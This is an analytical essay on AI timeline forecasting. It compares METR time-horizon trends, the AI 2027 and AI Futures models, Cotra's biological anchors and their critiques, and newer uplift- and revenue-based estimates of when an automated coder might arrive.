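METR prefers an exponential for a different reason. For models released between early 2019 and March 2025, the exponential fitted the data much better than either a straight line in the horizon itself or a hyperbola, which is a curve that reaches infinity on a finite date. METR also rejects the logistic, both because the data show no slowdown in growth and because, when all the points lie on the early part of an S-curve, small changes in them produce very different ceilings. That sensitivity is a good reason not to publish a ceiling, but it doesn't make a ceiling improbable. A forecaster who drops the logistic because its ceiling is hard to estimate has given it a probability of zero.

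### Whether later models favour one shape

In early 2026 the four curves were too close together for a measurement as rough as the Opus 4.6 estimate to distinguish them. The 2026 estimates seem to favour an upward bend. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and the estimated horizon rose from about five hours to about 12. On Moss's linear fit, with a doubling time of 4.3 months, it would have risen to only seven and a half. But the interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is more than three and a half doublings, or about 16 months of progress at that rate.

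The latest points also depend most on METR's modelling choices. When Barry changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes into successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, so a few careless failures there make the fitted curve shallower, which moves its 50% point to longer tasks.

Other changes to the analysis mostly have the same effect. Without the publicly available tasks, the horizon of Opus 4.6 was 7 hours 11 minutes. Barry did not put this down to cheating, because several of the public tasks are optimisation problems and the model seems to be very good at those. Correcting for errors in the estimated lengths of tasks might take 25–40% off its horizon, though Barry considers that figure very uncertain. The horizons of older models generally changed much less. If these corrections are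 right, they lower the right-hand end of the chart and leave the rest roughly where it was, which removes some of the apparent bend.

The doubling time holds up better. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis from late November, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertain human times and failed human attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error shifts the whole trend line without changing its slope if it affects all tasks equally, but an error that grows with task length would change the slope. Only five of METR's 31 longest tasks have measured human times. In *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026), Kwa passes on a colleague's worry that METR could for this reason have misjudged how much progress accelerated in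 2025.

A commenter on *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the faster recent trend, noted that the 50% and 80% horizons had historically risen together, but that the 50% horizon had begun to rise faster. The commenter passed on a friend's suggestion that noise had inflated the newest 50% estimates. Barry's experiment with the short tasks fits that suggestion, since removing a few easy failures lowered the 50% horizon and nearly doubled the 80% one.

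The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score without expressing it in human time, provides better evidence of acceleration. METR used the index in an assessment of Anthropic published in November 2026. According to the summary of the findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), capabilities have been advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the increase to AI doing AI research and saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further.

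An interval with a lower bound of 1.3 is evidence against a single straight line on that index, and the explanation gives some reason to expect more acceleration. But neither identifies the curve, because a quadratic, a curve with a singularity, and two straight lines joined in late 2025 would all show a doubled rate. Whether the rate will double again depends on which curve is right, and one change in the rate is not enough to tell.

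### The AI 2027 curve and its critics

The best-known forecast to use a superexponential horizon was *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. In the superexponential version of its timelines model, each doubling of the horizon took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes a time T, the time needed for all the doublings together is

T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = T / (1 − 0.9) = 10T

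With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months.

In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (June 2025), the pseudonymous blogger titotal objected, among other things, that the starting point hardly matters on such a curve. If the first doubling takes time T, ten doublings take 6.5T and 20 take 8.8T. An AI whose horizon is a thousand times shorter might need 20 doublings instead of ten, but with T at 4.5 months it would reach the same level only about ten months later. On an exponential, it would need another 45 months. The forecast therefore depended much less on METR's measurements of what AIs could do than a reader might have thought, and much more on the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

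titotal also argued that the model matched METR's earlier data poorly when run backwards, and that a chart its authors had circulated did not show the curve that the model really used. The authors had offered reasons for expecting acceleration, but titotal considered them far too weak to support this particular curve.

Eli Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. He accepted that titotal had found some mistakes and some poor communication, said they would fix most of them, and paid titotal a $500 bounty. He did not accept that the criticisms overturned the main conclusion, that AIs better than the best human programmers were a serious possibility by 2027. A forecaster can hold that conclusion while doubting that the curve is correct.

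Measurements soon went against the curve as drawn. In August 2025, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported METR's results for GPT-5, including an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. Another user replied that the superexponential line in *AI 2027* stood at four hours for the end of that year, and called the result strong evidence against it. In METR's March 2026 analysis, Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of only about 70 minutes. These results count against a bend that steep and early, but they are consistent with a gentler or later one. By November 2026, Mowshowitz judged that the speed-up of AI research was several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

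### The AI Futures Model

Lifland, Kokotajlo and others at the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, replaced their timelines model with the AI Futures Model at the end of 2025. In the new model, the time horizon depends on effective compute and not directly on the date. Finding better algorithms takes programming, experiments and good judgement about which experiments to run. As effective compute rises, AIs take over more of the programming and later more of the judgement, so algorithms improve faster, which makes effective compute rise faster too.

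The model's first major milestone is the *Automated Coder*, the point at which an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AIs. The model forecasts when this will happen by extending the relationship between effective compute and time horizon until the horizon reaches a required length. The shape of that relationship depends on a parameter called d, which the web version describes as how much easier or harder each doubling of the horizon gets.

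If one doubling of the horizon takes a certain number of orders of magnitude of effective compute, the next takes d times as many. When d is 1, every doubling takes the same number, so steady growth in effective compute makes the horizon grow exponentially. Doublings get harder if d is above 1 and easier if it is below 1. When they get easier, infinitely many doublings take only a finite number of orders of magnitude, just as they take a finite time in the *AI 2027* curve, where each doubling took 0.9 times as long as the last.

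The next table shows the effect of d alone, assuming that effective compute grows at a constant rate, the horizon is now 12 hours and the first doubling takes 4.3 months. Four doublings bring the horizon to a little over one working month, and 14 bring it to about 100 working years.

| d | 4 doublings | 14 doublings | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 1.5 years | 7.0 years | Never |
| 1 | 1.4 years | 5.0 years | Never |
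| 0.92 | 1.3 years | 3.1 years | 4.5 years |
| 0.85 | 1.1 years | 2.1 years | 2.4 years |

The values of d give very different dates for the long horizon but almost the same date for the short one. After more than a year of further measurements, the four forecasts would differ by only about five months, less than a third of the progress covered by the error bars on Opus 4.6. Data precise enough to tell the values of d apart would probably arrive only after the fastest of these curves had covered most of the distance to the long horizon.

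In the full model the effect is larger, because a delay in automating programming also delays AI's help with research. In an early version with default settings, raising d from 0.92 to 1 delayed artificial superintelligence (AI far beyond the best humans) from July 2034 to after 2045. With inputs chosen to resemble the *AI 2027* scenario, raising d from 0.85 to 1 delayed it from December 2027 to November 2034. Kwa notes that d can shift the arrival of the Automated Coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050, and that METR has little data on what d should be.

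### The argument from infinite horizons

The AI Futures Project's main reason for putting d below 1 does not come from fitting a curve. It runs roughly as follows:

1. AGI could do any task that people can do, however long, with a success rate of at least 80%.
2. Such an AI would have an infinite 80% time horizon.
3. Exponential growth never reaches infinity in a finite time.
4. So if AGI is ever built, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially.

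Kwa, whose own chart fits a straight line to the data, calls this a good argument. It also matches the intuition that someone who can manage a one-year software project probably has most of the skills needed for a two-year project, whereas going from a one-minute to a two-minute task may require new skills.

But the fourth statement includes the words "at some point", so the horizon could double at a constant rate until it reaches several years and only then take off. Every date before the take-off would be the same as on the straight line. A constant d below 1 requires the stronger assumption that doublings are already getting easier, by the same proportion each time. An AI also doesn't need an infinite horizon to pass most milestones. If the Automated Coder requires a horizon of 125 years, exponential growth would also reach it.

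The second statement is less secure than it looks, because METR defines the length of a task using only the times of people who succeeded. People often fail at long and difficult projects, so an AI exactly as good as they are might fail at more than half of the longest ones, and its 50% horizon would be finite. To have an infinite horizon, an AI would have to keep succeeding at tasks of any length that some person has completed. That is a higher standard than matching a typical professional, although a definition of AGI that demands the ability of *any* human might include it.

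### The objection from compounding errors

A separate objection is that long tasks have many steps, and an AI that behaves a little randomly will eventually make a mistake it can't recover from. Suppose that fatal mistakes occur at a constant rate λ per hour of task length. Then

P(success on a task of length t) = e^(−λt)

and the 50% horizon is ln 2 / λ, or about 0.69 divided by the error rate. Halving the error rate doubles the horizon. If developers halve it at regular intervals, the horizon grows exponentially, and it becomes infinite only if the error rate is exactly zero.

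One reply is that AIs learn to notice and repair their mistakes. This lowers λ, since only unrecoverable mistakes count, but may never bring it to zero. So the objection still defeats the conclusion that the horizon must become infinite. It does not show that growth stays exponential, because developers might halve the error rate at ever shorter intervals. The horizon would then grow faster than exponentially, which would be enough for a forecast with a finite threshold.

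The objection rests on the idea that longer tasks both offer more chances to slip and require more skill. One of METR's three-second tasks asks which of four files is a shell script. One of its eight-hour tasks is to speed up a financial testing tool thirtyfold by writing specialised code for graphics processors. The eight-hour task has more steps, but it also requires ideas that a weaker programmer wouldn't have, however careful they were. If lack of skill limits AIs, they may one day be able to do every task that people can, and the horizon should rise sharply. Steady exponential growth is more plausible if the limit is slips.

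GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about two and a quarter hours in METR's tests. When METR ran it repeatedly on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, six attempts at a task would all end the same way only about 3% of the time. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 AIs. When an AI attempted a task several times, all its attempts had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% they would expect if attempts were independent. So at these lengths an AI's failures depend much more on which task it faces than on luck during the attempt, which favours the explanation from skill. The pattern may not hold for projects lasting months, where rare slips have far more opportunities to occur. Nobody has yet run the test on projects that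 long.

Another finding by Nguyen and Fithian affects both sides. They dropped the assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans, and estimated the relationship from the data instead. Between about two and 30 minutes the curve was almost flat, so half-hour tasks were hardly more difficult for AIs than tasks of a few minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rose in nearly a straight line. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 therefore takes a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's chart.

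The same could happen with tasks longer than 30 hours, where METR's suite stops. If year-long tasks turn out to be hardly more difficult for AIs than month-long ones, the horizon will jump from a month to a year without the AIs improving any faster, and d will appear to be well below 1. If long projects bring new kinds of difficulty, such as working with other people, the horizon could stall even while AIs improve steadily. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in principle why longer tasks should continue the pattern of shorter ones. A value for d is therefore partly a belief about how difficult work lasting months or years is for AIs.

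## The level of compute or capability that counts as enough

Even a forecaster who knew exactly which curve AI will follow would have to decide how far along it the milestone lies. Nobody has observed that point, so forecasters have looked for a proxy. The best-known attempt starts from the human brain, because nature has produced general intelligence at least once and we can roughly estimate how much computation that took.

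*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), usually called Bio Anchors, turned this idea into a forecast of transformative AI (TAI) for Open Philanthropy. Cotra first estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative AI with 2020 algorithms, and then when somebody could afford that much. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains that there is no single obvious answer to how much computation "trained" the human brain. Cotra used six answers, called anchors, and gave each a weight.

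### Six estimates from biology

The *lifetime anchor* is the simplest. Cotra's central estimate is that a brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, and she assumed that a person takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to reach peak productivity. Multiplying these gives 10²⁴ FLOP. She then raised the figure a thousandfold, "somewhat arbitrarily", because AIs learn from far more data than people do. GPT-3, for example, was trained on about 100 human lifetimes' worth of text.

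The *evolution anchor* adds up the computation in all animal brains since the first neurons, a period of about 10¹⁶ seconds. Most of our ancestors over that time were tiny, so Cotra took the nematode worm as typical. With 10²¹ animals alive at once, each performing 10⁴ FLOP a second, the total is 10⁴¹ FLOP.

The other four anchors use a formula based on how existing AIs learn:

training compute = F × H × (K × P^α)

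F is the number of FLOP the AI performs per *subjective second*, the amount of experience a person gets through in one second. P is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. The expression in brackets is the number of training examples, which grows with P. H is the *effective horizon length*, or how much subjective time it takes to tell which of two similar AIs is better at the task. H is a property of the training, unlike METR's time horizon, which describes the tasks that a finished AI can complete.

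For the three *neural network anchors*, Cotra set F at about 10¹⁶, ten times her figure for the brain, and P at about 3 × 10¹⁴. Her values for K (1,700) and α (0.8) imply that training takes about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ examples. If H is one subjective year, or 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, the formula gives 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP. Cotra's median for long horizons, which allows for uncertainty in every term, is 10³⁸ FLOP.

Cotra considered H her biggest source of uncertainty and thought values from a second to several years were plausible. Transformative AI would probably have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. Evolution selected for that ability over generations lasting months or years, which suggests a long horizon. But learning to predict what comes next might take up most of the training compute, and an AI might be able to apply skills it learned on tasks lasting seconds to tasks that take days.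 She therefore used short, medium and long ranges as separate anchors.

The *genome anchor* keeps the long horizon but sets the parameter count at 750 million, the number of bytes in the human genome. Evolution searched through compact genomes that grow into brains, and perhaps researchers could do something similar.

| Anchor | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
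| Neural network, short horizon (up to 17 minutes) | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon (up to 12 days) | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon (up to 32 years) | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any anchor | none given | 10% |

### Where the weights came from

Cotra started with the evolution anchor, which requires the most computation, and worked down. She put a 90% probability on that amount or less being enough, partly because AIs had already learned to recognise objects and control movement with vastly less computation than evolution used. She thought 75% was also defensible, but couldn't see how anyone would defend 50% or less. She put 80% on the long-horizon anchor's amount or less being enough, and could imagine someone else choosing one third.

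Cotra next weighted the four anchors that require the least compute by how plausible she found them. These weights add up to 65%, which left 15% for the long-horizon anchor and 10% for evolution. She wrote that this division depends on "intuitive priors that may differ from person to person".

Cotra did take into account that nobody had yet trained a transformative AI. Training DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, had taken about 10²³ FLOP and cost around $1 million. If that much compute were enough, some company would surely have noticed. Cotra therefore ruled out requirements below 10²³ FLOP and partly discounted those up to 10²⁷. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and about 10% of the short-horizon anchor's. The lifetime anchor's median rose from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP, and the other anchors hardly changed.

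The three anchors below the medium-horizon one have a combined weight of 35%, and so do the possibilities above it, so the middle of the combined distribution has to fall near the medium-horizon estimate. A thousandfold error in Cotra's estimate for nematodes would not have moved that middle much.

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, combining these requirements with forecasts of spending, hardware prices and algorithms gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. About half of the remaining 20% comes from the table's last row, because Cotra assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century if it required more compute than the evolution anchor. When she announced the report in *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that she had not pinned down many of the inputs. Even so, in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*,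 Cotra (2022) recalls that the results were roughly close to her overall view at the time.

### Whether averaging guesses produces knowledge

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, thought the whole approach was a mistake. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he imagines arguing with a series of forecasters. The first is the roboticist Hans Moravec, who projected in 1988 that strong AI would arrive in about 2010.

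Yudkowsky objects that the compute needed for AGI depends on how it is built, which nobody will know until the builders are close to succeeding. The compute used by a brain or by evolution would tell us how much an unknown design needs only if there were a dependable ratio between the two. Without such a ratio, the anchors are guesses about a process the forecaster doesn't understand, and their average is another guess. Yudkowsky did think it predictable that people would eventually build AGI, but he thought forecasters almost never get the date of a new invention right until it is about two years away.

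Cotra had some evidence for a ratio from a brief comparison of human technologies with their natural counterparts by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano found that the technologies usually cost three to five orders of magnitude more to make and use one to three orders more energy. One sceptical commenter worried that an eight-page document was very weak support for assuming that the ratio is about the same in different fields, though they could see what would strengthen it. It also isn't obvious that a rule about the cost of making physical objects should apply to training a computer program.

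"Averaging" can mean two different operations, and the objection is more damaging to one of them. If six people measure the same table, averaging their results cancels out some of their errors. Cotra's anchors, by contrast, are rival hypotheses, and at most one can be the best description of the requirement. Giving each a weight is an ordinary and sound way to express uncertainty. In the first section's formula for arrival, the weights supply P(C* = c), the probability that a given threshold is the true one. But weighting can't produce more knowledge than went into the weights, and Cotra said that hers came largely from intuition.

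Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy's work on the subject, replied in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of the critique seemed aimed at assumptions the report explicitly did not make, for example about how people would develop transformative AI. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, he accepted most of the weaknesses critics had named but still found the method useful. On this reading, researchers may find a cheaper way, but if they don't, a training run on the scale of evolution would probably work. The date when such a run becomes affordable is therefore a soft upper limit on when transformative AI arrives.

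Yudkowsky had anticipated a version of this reply. He answered that ignorance could also make the first AGI require far more compute than biology, and that Cotra's proposal already required about ten trillion times as much compute as the estimates of earlier forecasters, who had considered only a single brain. So the upper limit also depends on a judgement, Cotra's 90%. It seems easier to defend than the individual weights, since it requires only that an enormous amount of compute would somehow be enough.

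Yudkowsky also expected AGI sooner than Cotra did. He reasoned that if deep learning would not produce AGI until the 2050s, people looking hard for a better method would probably find one before then.

### The retrospective

Six years later the blogger Scott Alexander compared the report's inputs with what had happened. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* puts the distance from the AI of 2020 to the threshold at about twelve orders of magnitude. Cotra had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it had grown 10.7-fold. Dividing the gap by the yearly growth, as in the toy case, gives the wait:

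12 / log₁₀ 3.6 = 12 / 0.556 ≈ 22 years

12 / log₁₀ 10.7 = 12 / 1.029 ≈ 12 years

Starting from 2020, the slower rate crosses the threshold in about 2042 and the faster one in about 2032. Cotra's median was later than either, so her forecast must have included a slowdown in growth at some point. To cover twelve orders of magnitude by 2052, effective compute would have to grow only about 2.4-fold a year on average.

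A ten-year error therefore came from a trend, not from the threshold. With growth at the true rate, Cotra's threshold would have had to be wrong by ten orders of magnitude to produce the same error. This counts against the view that choosing the threshold is the only difficulty and that we can trust the trend.

Most of the error came from Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress. She expected better algorithms to raise efficiency by about 30% a year, but they raised it by 200% a year, or threefold. Correcting this alone shortens the wait from 22 years to 13. Her forecasts of spending and of the price of computation were quite good, and correcting the growth in compute as well brings the wait to 12 years.

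Cotra reached the 30% by lowering a measured trend. She said that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main component. Her chief source was a study of programs that classify images, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 program had halved every 16 months, equivalent to efficiency growing by about 68% a year. She lowered this figure because researchers could optimise directly for that benchmark, whereas nobody could measure their progress on a transformative task. Her reasoning was sensible, but the adjustment went in the wrong direction, since later work found that efficiency improves much faster on difficult tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made the simple improvements. Had she kept the 68%, the wait would have been 18 years.

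So even the trend contained a judgement from outside the data. Cotra had measurements for one kind of task but needed a growth rate for another, and she could not derive that rate from any measurements available in 2020.

Two critics had noticed the weak point. The blogger nostalgebraist remarked in passing that the forecast of algorithmic progress rested on a single paper. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that progress would be faster and objected that the model used single values for such inputs instead of treating them as uncertain. As a result, the model gave less than a 10% chance to timelines as short as the median forecast of 2026.

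Alexander infers that the differences between the anchors matter little compared with the growth rate. The table shows how many years effective compute takes to grow from 10²³ FLOP, the level of the best AIs in 2020, to each anchor's median.

| Anchor | At 3.6× a year | At 10.7× a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 9 | 5 |
| Short horizon | 14 | 8 |
| Genome | 19 | 10 |
| Medium horizon | 21 | 11 |
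| Long horizon | 27 | 15 |
| Evolution | 32 | 17 |

The short-horizon and evolution anchors give dates 18 years apart at the slower growth rate and almost ten years apart at the faster one. Disagreement about the threshold therefore matters less when growth is faster, but the difference between 2028 and 2037 is still important to anyone deciding what to do now.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* also treats the short-horizon anchor as refuted, because METR has found that AIs can already do most tasks that take people seconds. This confuses the horizon of the tasks an AI can do with the horizon of its training. Cotra's short-horizon anchor is the hypothesis that training on short stretches of experience is enough, however long the tasks the AI can do afterwards. Language models learn largely by predicting the next piece of text and now complete tasks that take people hours, which if anything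 supports the anchor.

The retrospective also does not test the threshold itself. With the corrected growth rates, a later version of Cotra's model gives AGI in 2030, which Alexander notes is about what people expected in 2026. But AGI had not arrived by then, so the model's date could be compared only with other forecasts.

### A rebuttal

One reader replied on the forum LessWrong that the retrospective had criticized the method too mildly. The reply begins with Fermi estimates, which multiply several rough guesses to get an unknown quantity. If five guesses are each wrong by a factor of two, in random directions, the product is typically wrong by a factor of only about 4.7 (2^√5). But this works only when every guess is roughly right. A person can estimate the number of car dealerships in America this way because they have some idea of how often people buy cars, but nobody had a similar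 sense of how much compute AGI would require.

The reply also rejects Alexander's defence that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out. If an economist forecast growth of 2.5%, with a low scenario in which Christ returns and a high one in which aliens share their technology, the two scenarios would also cancel out, but they would make anyone doubt the 2.5%. The critic saw an anchor based mostly on nematodes as a similar warning sign.

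This seems too harsh on the evolution anchor, which was included to represent a very high requirement and had a weight of only 10%. But the critic is right that symmetry is not evidence for the middle. The median fell near the medium-horizon anchor because of how Cotra weighted the anchors, and she might have weighted them differently.

The third criticism concerns what had sped AI up. From 2024, developers found that trained AIs do better when they use more computation on each problem. By one estimate, training GPT-5 took about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, only two and a half times as much as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had taken about 100 times as much as the one before. If much of the recent progress came from this new method, which training compute does not include, Yudkowsky was closer to the truth than Alexander allows.

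Another reader replied that this was a one-off gain, because using more computation per problem soon costs more than hiring a person and so can't replace many further orders of magnitude of training compute. Both readers could be right, since the gain was large enough to change a forecast of the next two years but probably too small to matter much over a gap of twelve orders of magnitude.

### What later models did with the threshold

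Tom Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model updated Bio Anchors. It still needed a compute requirement as an input, but it added the possibility that AI would speed up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Davidson's growth rates were close to Cotra's, so they were also too low. In a 2025 assessment, John Crox replaced them with Epoch AI's measurements, and the median fell to 2030. Correcting the growth rates therefore moved the median more than accounting for AI's effect on AI research did.

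Epoch AI's Direct Approach, whose simulation the first section described, uses measurements of language models instead of biology. As training compute grows, a language model's errors in predicting text shrink in a regular way. Each error is a small clue that a machine wrote the text, and a judge who reads enough can add up the clues. More compute leaves fewer clues per page, so the judge has to read for longer. The argument is that if an AI's work is indistinguishable from an expert's over the length of a research paper, the AI can do research of about that length.

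This ties the requirement to a measured trend, but someone still has to decide what length of text is enough, and errors shrink slowly. Suppose it takes 100 times as much compute to halve the number of clues per page. Then each doubling of the required length raises the threshold by two orders of magnitude, which adds about two years if compute grows 10.7-fold a year. The forecasts of someone who requires a paper and someone who requires a book could easily be a decade apart. The requirement might also be too high, since an AI could transform the economy while its writing was still easy to recognise.

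Daniel Kokotajlo, later of the AI Futures Project, liked Cotra's framework but replaced the biological anchors with his own estimates of how much compute AGI would need. This approach shows that the threshold is a judgement. It also produced shorter timelines, which have held up better than Cotra's.

However, a date that holds up is only weak evidence for the threshold behind it, because errors in the threshold and the growth rate can cancel out and go unnoticed until the inputs are checked. A forecaster in 2020 who accepted growth of 3.6-fold a year but thought the threshold was 6.5 orders of magnitude away instead of twelve would have forecast 2032, the same date as someone with Cotra's threshold and the correct growth rate. But at the true rate, effective compute grows by 6.5 orders of magnitude in a little over six years, and transformative AI had not arrived by late 2026.

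### How long a task an Automated Coder must manage

The same gap appears when forecasts use measured capability, because users of the AI Futures Model have to choose the time horizon that an Automated Coder needs. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reports that Kokotajlo cut the required 80% horizon from three years to one, citing how impressive Claude Opus 4.6 was.

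Over the same three months, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The requirement was only part of the reason. METR had also revised its tasks, newer AIs had stayed on the fast trend, and Kokotajlo had shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 to 4 months.

A straight-line calculation shows roughly how much each change matters. Opus 4.6 had an 80% time horizon of about 70 minutes, and a working year is about 2,000 hours.

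| Required 80% horizon | Doubling time | Doublings needed | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 5.5 months | 12.3 | 68 months |
| 3 years | 4 months | 12.3 | 49 months |
| 1 year | 4 months | 10.7 | 43 months |

The shorter doubling time brings the date forward by about a year and a half, and the lower requirement brings it forward by another six months. The full model gives earlier dates because growth accelerates in it. But this simple calculation suggests that here too, the change in the trend affected the date more than the change in the requirement.

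Opus 4.6 influenced the forecast twice. Its measured horizon was part of the trend, and the impression it made lowered the horizon the forecast required. This isn't double counting if the AI was more useful than its horizon would have led people to expect, since that would be a reason to think a shorter horizon is enough. Someone impressed *because* the horizon was long would be using the same evidence twice, and forecasters can't easily tell which of these explains their own impression.

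A requirement such as a one-year horizon also needs to specify the tasks on which the horizon is measured. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that, compared with METR's tasks, the 50% horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check, and two or three times shorter on tasks picked at random from the work of AI companies. The horizon is therefore 40 to 60 times longer on the easily checked tasks than on ordinary company work, a difference of more than five doublings. At four months per doubling, AIs would reach a one-year horizon on the easily checked tasks almost two years earlier.

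### Uplift as an alternative

By August the three forecasters had come to see these weaknesses as serious. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, write that it is unclear what horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or even whether any finite one does. They now preferred *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up the software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they extrapolate uplift minus 1, which they assume grows exponentially. If u is today's uplift, u* is the uplift of an Automated Coder, and T is the time in which uplift minus 1 doubles, then

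wait = T × log₂((u* − 1) / (u − 1))

Kokotajlo's medians were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. The fraction is therefore (20 − 1)/(2 − 1), or 19. Growth by that factor takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The next table changes one input at a time and counts from August 2026.

| Uplift now | Doubling time | Uplift required | Automated Coder |
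|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | September 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | November 2027 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | September 2027 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2029 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | April 2030 |

The full AI Futures Model gives a requirement of 32 in the median case. Kokotajlo and his colleagues thought that was too high, because people can hand coding work to AIs in ways that use more labour than they would need themselves. Choosing 32 over 20 delays the date by less than four months. The two horizon requirements in this debate, one year and 125 years, are seven doublings apart, which adds more than two years even if each doubling takes only four months. The choice of threshold therefore affects the date less when the requirement is set in terms of uplift, which is a good argument for uplift as far as the threshold alone is concerned.

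The other rows show that the uncertainty has moved into the estimate of uplift. METR's study estimated uplift at between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees, surveyed in April 2026, put their own uplift at 4 on average, which is probably an exaggeration. The forecast date moves by two and a half years between the lowest and highest of these figures. An *AI 2027* author conceded in a comment on the AI Futures Project's blog that uplift is hard to measure and that its absolute level is very uncertain.

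Exaggeration affects the doubling time less. If employees always overstate uplift minus 1 by the same factor, its doubling time is unaffected, so the estimate would be wrong only if they had come to exaggerate more. According to the Anthropic surveys, uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus 1 rose twelvefold and doubled about every two months. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* lengthens this to 3.5 months because the latest model at the time was above Anthropic's usual trend.

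The requirement may also be less well known than the forecasters suggest. Suppose, as a simplification, that AIs do part of the coding instantly and people do the rest at their old speed. An uplift of 20 then means that AIs do 95% of the work, and an uplift of 32 means about 97%. A company that would rather lose all its engineers than its AIs might need AIs that can do 99%, an uplift of 100. With Kokotajlo's other inputs, that requirement would add a year to the date in the table's first row.

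Still, moving the uncertainty from the end of the trend to its beginning helps somewhat, because better studies could measure today's uplift more accurately, while no study available now can measure what an Automated Coder will require. A commenter on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* had already said that a solid trend in uplift would be significantly better than METR's horizons for this purpose, but surveys of employees at one company do not yet provide one.

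### Revenue, and a smaller model

In the full AI Futures Model, uplift affects the date indirectly, through a part of the model that converts AI capability into a coding speed-up. This part has three free settings. Today's uplift fixes the first. The second describes how the difficulty of coding tasks is distributed, for instance whether a long tail of tasks remains after AIs can do most of the work. The third is the capability of an Automated Coder, the level at which AIs can do all the tasks. Users of the original version set this third value with a time horizon. In the new version, they enter how fast uplift is rising today, and the model calculates the third value from that and the other two settings.

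The forecasters' other new anchor is revenue. They fitted an exponential curve to the leading AI developer's annual revenue, which has risen tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They also guessed how much revenue a company would have when it first built an Automated Coder. Anyone can look up a developer's approximate revenue, but the threshold is again unclear. Revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company sets aside for customers. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year, and the forecasters assumed that growth would slow to between fivefold and sevenfold a year. At those rates, a tenfold error in the required revenue moves the date by 14 to 17 months.

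Thomas Kwa of METR made a smaller version of the model, with eight parameters and no time horizons. It assumes that the share of AI research and development that AIs can do follows an S-curve as effective compute grows, and it puts 99% automation at around 2032. With so few parameters, a reader can see which assumptions drive the result. But the forecaster still has to choose the milestone, and choosing 90% instead of 99% gives a noticeably earlier date. On an S-curve of this kind, getting from 90% to 99% takes about as much growth in effective compute as getting from 50% to 92%.

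### How well the new anchors constrain the date

Kokotajlo got similar dates for the Automated Coder from horizons, uplift and revenue, although he had guessed the inputs without working out the results. Lifland and colleagues call this a somewhat encouraging sign. It would be more encouraging if different people had supplied the inputs, because one person's impression of how fast AI is moving can influence all three sets of guesses. The forecasters also acknowledge that they may have leaned towards their existing views.

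The forecasts they published in August also remained far apart:

| Forecaster | 10% by | 50% by | 90% by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

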